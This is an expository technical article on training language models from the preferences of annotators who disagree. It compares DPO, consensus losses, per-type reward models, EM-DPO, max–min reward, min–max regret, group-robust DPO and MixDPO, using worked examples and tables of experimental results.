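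The method also relies on people sometimes choosing the response they like less, since types with opposite preferences can't agree otherwise. To apply it to the offensive response, one could have nine type A users and one type B user label each pair. They would all agree about once in 6,400 pairs, and the unanimous labels would favour the inoffensive response by about 400 to 1. But if type B users clicked the offensive response by accident 1% of the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the accidents would count as evidence that type B users object much less strongly.

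### The simulation and the language-model experiment

Shirali and colleagues tested the variance correction and the consensus loss in their simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, where DPO favoured the middle position and the best policy for average reward favoured the two outer ones. With α = 1, the variance correction moved the policy's preference to the outer positions, and larger values of α brought the policy closer to the best one. Larger values may help because they compensate for the formula for $V$, which tends to underestimate large differences between users. The consensus loss largely recovered the best policy, and the researchers attribute the remaining deviations to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

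In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but replaced the original labels with simulated ones from three user types. These users cared only about the combined length of the prompt and response. One type preferred long texts, one short and one medium. Because the researchers had defined the rewards, they could check the trained models against the true average reward.

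For the anonymous dataset, a randomly chosen type labelled each of the 160,800 training pairs. For the consensus dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew labels from all three types until the three labels agreed. They trained a reward model and a policy on each dataset, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The table shows how often the models' ranking of the two responses in a test pair matched the ranking by average reward.

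| | Anonymous labels, standard loss | Unanimous labels, consensus loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, average | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Reward model, range over five seeds | 85.4–92.3% | 92.0–95.3% |
| Policy, average | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Policy, range over five seeds | 65.6–68.8% | 66.6–75.2% |

The consensus loss did better with every seed, although the policy's gain varied from 1 to 9 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues say the average gain of 4.3 points amounts to 368 additional test cases, but 4.3% of their 17,104 test pairs is about 735.

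The comparison favours the consensus loss because both datasets contain the same number of pairs, but the consensus dataset took more labels to build. Each consensus pair took at least three labels, and about 12 on average where every type was evenly split. With a fixed budget, developers would have to choose between one anonymous label for each of many pairs and unanimous labels for far fewer, and the experiment doesn't show which would produce the better model.

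Repeated sampling also avoided the loss's main practical problem, which is that the original method loses most of the pairs on which the types disagree. Every pair stayed in the data here because a simulated user can answer as often as necessary, but real annotators would not answer that often.

The choice of training method mattered more than the choice of loss. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with average reward 22 percentage points more often than a DPO policy trained on the same labels. Pooling can't explain this, since both methods had the same pooled labels and would learn the same Borda ranking in the idealised case. A language model's probabilities may be a poor way to represent preferences about length. The researchers did not test the variance correction on a language model, and they did not use real differences of opinion in this experiment.

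### One reward model for each user type

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical alternative, which uses every label and still aims for the exact average. The discard theorem covers only losses that train the policy directly, so developers can avoid it by training separate reward models first:

1. Train one reward model on the labels from each user type.
2. Average the models' scores for each response, weighted by the types' shares of the population.
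3. Use the average scores to relabel the comparisons.
4. Train the policy on the new labels with ordinary DPO.

Each reward model is trained on people who share one reward function, so the Bradley–Terry model fits its data. The models' arbitrary constants don't affect the ranking by average score. The new labels all come from one reward function, as DPO assumes.

In the summary example, the long summary's average reward is one third of a unit higher than the medium summary's. The relabelled data should therefore favour the long summary in 58% of comparisons with the medium one. To preserve this percentage, developers have to draw the new labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Always choosing the response with the higher score would preserve the order but not the size of the gap.

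This method needs only one label per pair, as long as the dataset records the labeller's type. The types can differ in size. But developers have to train and store a reward model for every type, and a type with few labellers may supply too few labels to train a good one. Strong preferences also remain hard to measure.

The recorded types must also match real differences in taste. If developers sort annotators by age and people of the same age disagree, each reward model pools their labels and makes the same kind of error as DPO within a smaller group. Shirali and colleagues mention questionnaires as one way to identify an annotator's type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) instead try to infer types from annotators' choices in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

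### Getting more from anonymous labels

The impossibility result allows for every kind of population, so anonymous labels can be enough if we restrict how users' tastes vary. Aouad and colleagues assume that users' rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for every user whose reward gap between two responses is 3 units above the average gap, there is another whose gap is 3 units below it.

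Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. If the average gap is zero, each user with a gap of $a$ has a counterpart with a gap of $-a$, and since $\sigma(a) + \sigma(-a) = 1$, the labels split evenly. Raising every user's gap by the same amount then pushes the share of labels favouring the response with the higher average reward above one half.

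DPO can still rank responses incorrectly when there are more than two, even if tastes are symmetric, because its loss also depends on the sizes of the majorities. Aouad and colleagues replace this loss with one that counts only whether the reward predicts the right winner, and call the result the sign estimator. In practice, they use a smooth approximation because the exact loss has no useful gradient.

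The researchers tested the sign estimator with 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated each simulated person's preferences over pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard method ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average utility, compared with 8% for the sign estimator, although the researchers had not made the tastes symmetric. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into groups. But the simulated people mostly agreed, with two people's preferences differing by only 10 percentage points on average, so the test gives little evidence about sharply divided populations.

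The symmetry assumption excludes cases where a mild majority conflicts with a strongly opposed minority. In the example of the offensive response, nine users in ten are slightly above the average gap and one is far below it, so the sign estimator would follow the majority, as DPO does. It would also rank the medium summary first. Developers can't check the assumption from anonymous labels, because symmetric and asymmetric populations can produce the same percentages.

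Another possibility is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence and decides once it reaches a threshold. People tend to decide faster when their preferences are stronger. The paper proves that choices and response times together identify the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. For the offensive response, type B's choices would be fast and most of type A's would be slow, a difference that the 56% figure doesn't show.

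Response times take almost no effort to record and don't require developers to track anyone. However, the proof depends on the drift-diffusion model accurately describing how annotators decide. Comparing two long texts takes time even for someone with a strong preference, and an annotator who stops to answer the phone would appear nearly indifferent.

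## Inferring user types and protecting the worst-off

If a dataset records which choices came from the same annotator but not that annotator's type, developers can try to infer the types from the choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* introduces EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into types and trains a separate policy for each one. A further step produces a single policy for everyone that is meant to limit how much any type loses.

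### Sorting annotators and training a policy for each type

Developers choose the number of types, $K$, in advance and start with $K$ policies. EM-DPO then alternates between two steps. It follows the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard way to separate data that come from a mixture of unknown groups. The first step calculates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

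$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$th choice, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of that choice under policy $k$'s implicit reward.

In the example, 90% of users (type A) mildly prefer a response that the other 10% (type B) find offensive. If the two policies already describe their types accurately, an annotator who picks the inoffensive response has a 23% probability of belonging to type B, because type B makes that choice almost every time and type A makes it 38% of the time. If the annotator makes the same choice in five such comparisons, the probability rises to 94%.

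The second step updates each type's share to the average of these probabilities. It then trains each type's policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type. The example annotator's comparisons get a weight of 0.94 for type B's policy and 0.06 for type A's. The two steps then repeat, with the better policies giving better probabilities in the next round.

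The policies need different starting points because identical policies would all explain each choice equally well, so the first step could not distinguish between user types. The researchers start with groups from k-means, a simpler clustering method. They acknowledge that the result depends on this starting point and that the algorithm can converge to a poor solution.

### Why one binary choice per person is not enough

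Suppose each annotator makes only one comparison, and half the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If the first half prefer one response to another by Δ, the pooled share of labels for it is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-\Delta) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. This holds for every pair of responses and every value of Δ. A bitterly divided population therefore produces the same 50–50 labels as one in which nobody has any preference. No number of annotators can distinguish the two.

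Choices among three responses can reveal different types of user. In the table, one type of user gives the responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. Both types choose according to Luce's rule.

| Population | Any pair | First of three | Second of three | Third of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed types | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

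The second response wins half its comparisons against each of the others, but it is nobody's favourite, so few people pick it when all three are available.

The general result comes from a 2012 paper in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. It assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as its relevance or style, and that the weights differ between users. If users follow Luce's rule, the shares of people who pick each response determine the whole distribution of weights under four conditions:

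- Each person chooses among at least three responses.
- The responses people see don't depend on their tastes.
- The features vary continuously, in every direction around zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

The distribution of weights also determines the average reward, so under these conditions anonymous choices among three responses can in principle reveal that average, which anonymous pairs can't. But the theorem assumes unlimited users and doesn't specify how many are enough. A strong preference that very few people hold still barely changes the labels. Real texts also can't vary continuously in every feature, and the researchers leave rewards that aren't weighted sums as an open problem.

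Alternatively, each person could make many binary choices. If the comparisons differ enough from one another, a person's choice probabilities determine their weights. However, each person needs at least as many comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a realistic reward model.

### How well EM-DPO finds the types

To test the claim about three responses, the researchers used 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire, such as "act wild and crazy". They invented three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each of these two made up 30% of the simulated users, and the third made up 40%. Each user made one choice. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, and measured how often a policy ranked the two phrases in a test pair the same way the user did. For methods with several policies, they used the policy that suited each personality best.

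| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per true type | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| k-means groups, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| k-means groups, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Ordinary DPO does little better than chance for the opposed personalities, as expected, because their labels cancel and leave only the third personality's tastes. A third option improves EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposed pair, but that accuracy is still much closer to chance than to the accuracy with known types. The third option also slightly reduces accuracy for the third personality.

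The second dataset was GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The researchers simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions. Every user made many binary choices, so the proof about single choices doesn't apply. EM-DPO's average accuracy across the four countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for separate policies trained with the true countries.

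EM-DPO's reward margins were larger, averaging 1.38, compared with 1.03 for ordinary DPO and 1.11 using the true countries. The researchers suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But its accuracy was slightly lower than with the true countries, so the larger margins may only mean that its policies separated responses more sharply.

### Max–min reward

Developers who have a policy or reward model for each type still need a rule for combining them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed maximising the reward of the type that receives the least. They motivated this with an impossibility result about training on a single reward. For type $u$ with population share $\eta_u$, the gap between the resulting policy and the best policy for that type is at least

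$$C\,\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

where ε measures how much the type's choices differ from those of the other types, and $C$ depends on the model and its features. The bound is larger for small and unusual types. It doesn't favour any particular way of combining types, though. When two types have different best policies, no single policy can match both, and that includes the one that max–min reward selects.

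Their method also infers the types, but it assigns each annotator entirely to the reward model that best explains that person's choices. During policy training, it repeatedly finds the type with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while max–min training made them both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't test a case in which satisfying one type of user means failing the other.

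A larger experiment used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating two types of user. When one type had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. On one of three datasets, the max–min policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the first type's standard and 60.0% by the second's. The policy trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1% by the same two standards.

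The method learned its reward models from data in which the two types were equally common, so it is fairer to compare it with training on a single reward learned from equal numbers of both types. That training had win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. Max–min training still did better, but by a smaller margin.

### Min–max regret

EM-DPO's final step uses regret instead of reward. A type's regret is the expected reward it loses because developers use a common policy π instead of the type's own policy $\pi_k$:

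$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}[r_k(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(y)]$$

The goal is to make the largest regret as small as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The two rules differ on the offensive response. Without the penalty, let $p$ be the probability that the policy produces $y_2$, the response type B finds offensive. Type A's regret is $0.5(1-p)$ and type B's is $10.5p$. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 0.5/11$, or about 4.5%. Under max–min reward, type B has the lower reward whenever $p$ is above zero, so the policy never produces $y_2$.

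| Rule | Share of $y_2$ | Share of $y_2$ after adding 20 to all of type B's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0% | 0% |
| Max–min reward | 0% | 100% |
| Min–max regret | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Adding 20 to the other type's rewards changes nobody's choices, but it makes type A the worse-off type whatever the policy does. Maximising the minimum reward then means following type A's preferences alone. Smaller constants give intermediate results.

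Regret avoids this problem because the added constant appears in both terms of the formula and cancels. The earlier theorem supporting weighted sums doesn't rule out regret, because regret also depends on the alternatives available to each type.

Because of that dependence, min–max regret, like the Borda count, can reverse the order of two responses when a third becomes available. Suppose developers add a third response, which type A rates at 10.5 and type B at −400. Type A's regret under either original response is then much larger. The min–max policy never produces the new response, because type B would lose too much, but it raises the share of $y_2$ from 4.5% to 91%.

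Regret does not solve the problem of scale either. If type B's utilities were halved and its choice precision doubled, the labels would stay the same, but the share of $y_2$ would rise from 4.5% to 8.7%.

The two rules also give different results for the short, medium and long summaries. Max–min reward always produces the medium summary, whereas min–max regret selects the coin toss between short and long, which limits every type's loss to 2 units. If all of the third type's rewards were 2 units higher, max–min reward would select the coin toss too.

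### Training for low regret

EM-DPO can calculate regret without a separate reward model, because each type's policy has an implicit reward and the unknown constant in it cancels. Minimising the largest regret directly takes a lot of computation, since the model must keep generating new responses and every type's policy must score them. The researchers instead use an approximation that takes less computation. They train one policy with DPO on everyone's comparisons, measure each type's regret, give more weight to comparisons from annotators whose types have high regret, and repeat.

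This approximation pools the labels again, but with different weights. In the idealised case, each round produces a Borda ranking for a population in which some types count for more than their share of the users. The approximation can therefore reach only the policies that DPO produces under some weighting of the types, and the policy with the lowest maximum regret may not be one of them.

The researchers also describe a version that skips this training and picks one of the types' policies at random for each response. Finding the best probability for each policy then means solving a small mathematical game, which a computer can do quickly. This version would find the 4.5% solution exactly, but it can't give a compromise response unless some type's own policy would produce it.

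In the experiments, the reweighted policy had the lowest maximum regret on both datasets:

| Method | Survey questions | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted DPO | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Types' policies, each equally likely | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The improvement in regret over ordinary DPO is 46% on the survey questions and 17% on the personality phrases. But the method calculates regret from the types it has inferred. Where it has sorted people badly, as it often did with the opposed personalities, low regret doesn't show that real groups of people are better off.

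### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, took a third approach, which minimises the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons. During training, a group's weight grows with the losses it has accumulated. The method doesn't infer types, so the dataset must include a group label for every comparison. It also adds the label to the prompt, which lets the model give different groups different answers.

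A DPO loss measures how badly the policy predicts a group's choices, not how badly it treats the group. A group that chooses almost at random has a high loss under any policy. The difference matters most if the group label isn't available when people use the model. In the example of the offensive response, both types' losses equal log 2 when the two implicit rewards are equal, and any gap between the rewards raises one type's loss above that. The method therefore leaves the policy where it started. With a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the model would produce the offensive response half the time, which is less than the 92% under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 but far more than under either max–min reward or min–max regret.

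In simulations with 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO, both when groups differed in size and when some groups' choices were harder to learn than others'. Giving groups more weight the smaller they were helped only with the differences in size.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested a version based on identity preference optimisation (IPO) on Gemma 2B, using GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. Even before preference training, the model had been worst at predicting answers from two of the countries, so unequal results don't always come from unequal amounts of preference data. The researchers warn that focusing on the worst group may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance. They offer a setting to balance worst-group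 and average performance, but don't settle how to choose it.

### Letting preference strength vary

A different way to avoid choosing a number of types is to assume that people vary continuously. In ordinary DPO, β multiplies the gap between two responses' log probability ratios, $h/\beta$, where $h$ is the gap in implicit reward. *MixDPO* replaces this fixed multiplier with a random one, κ, whose distribution the model learns during training:

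$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\big[\sigma(\kappa\,h/\beta)\big]$$

The dataset needs no annotator information. The researchers tried a lognormal and a gamma distribution for κ. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' answers against those of the model before preference training. The table shows how often the trained models won.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
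| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The lognormal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere, although only its gain for Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains, but on HH-RLHF it lost 11 and 17 percentage points. On PRISM, Pythia's average reward margins also rose when every demographic group had equal weight.

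The multiplier is always positive, so the method allows people to differ in how strongly they prefer a response but not in which response they prefer, as the paper acknowledges. With two responses, the one preferred in most labels therefore ranks first, even if it is the offensive one.

### Choosing whose labels to collect

Developers can also try to protect badly served users before training, when they decide whose labels to pay for. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider datasets in which an AI model guesses each person's choices from a profile. The guesses are better for some people than for others, and the developers can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real labels.

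The method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, repeatedly picks the label with the largest estimated benefit, which is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,\big(U_i + \varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error in the guess about person $i$'s choice on prompt $j$, $M$ is the number of prompts, and $w_i$ is a priority the developers set. $U_i$ is the current accuracy of that person's labels, where 1 is perfect, and ε is a small constant. Lower values of ρ give more weight to people whose labels are less accurate. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the same improvement counts about twice as much for someone whose accuracy is 0.70 as for someone whose accuracy is 0.85.

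Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of synthetic people. Before they collected any labels, accuracy for the worst-represented tenth was 77–78%. Collecting 20% of the labels raised it to 87–88%, compared with about 82% when the labels were chosen at random. Most of the gain came from targeting likely errors. Giving more weight to the worst-off, by lowering ρ from 1 to −5, added at most 0.3 percentage points.

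The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the mixture of real and guessed labels. With only a fifth of the real labels, the policies achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from using all of them. The best competing method achieved 50% to 59%, but the difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In the two collections where the researchers varied the fairness settings (ρ and the priorities), the policies' scores differed by at most 0.13 points, so these settings had almost no effect on the trained model.

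The "real" labels came from existing synthetic datasets, not from people. Thirteen human raters judged some of the final answers, and on average they ranked the method's answers about as highly as those of a model trained on all the labels. The method avoids the conflict between user types because the policy receives each person's profile and can tailor its answers to that person.

### How many types there are, and how much each should count

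EM-DPO, by contrast, depends on developers choosing the right number of types. The researchers tried several numbers and chose four for both datasets because the reward margins barely improved beyond that, but they had built the personality data from only three types. Their test also used a validation set with plenty of data from every type, which developers wouldn't have if they didn't know the types. If developers choose too few types, people who disagree share a policy, and DPO pools their labels as before. If they choose too many, the algorithm may treat a chance pattern as a group of people.

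Small types are hard to find. If type B made up 1% of annotators instead of 10%, an annotator who chose the inoffensive response five times would have only a 57% probability of belonging to it, even with an accurate policy for each type. The algorithm would also have to learn type B's policy from only 15 of 1,500 annotators. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that dividing a population more finely leaves fewer people in each group and so makes estimates about each group less certain.

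A small type that the algorithm does find can have a lot of influence, because neither max–min reward nor min–max regret depends on a type's size. If only one user in a thousand found $y_2$ offensive, average reward would favour $y_2$, but min–max regret would produce it only 4.5% of the time. That may be right if the response does serious harm. It is harder to defend if the type is an artefact of choosing too many types. Average reward is less sensitive to this mistake, because splitting a type in two leaves the average unchanged if both halves keep the same rewards.

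Developers can avoid a compromise by keeping a separate policy for each type, but then they have to know each user's type. A new user could answer a few comparisons, and the first step of EM-DPO would use the answers to calculate the probability that the user belongs to each type. One answer reveals little, as the 23% in the example shows. Each extra type also requires developers to train and store another policy.

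Overall statistics may not reveal mistakes in this matching. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall rate of 50% exactly right, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.
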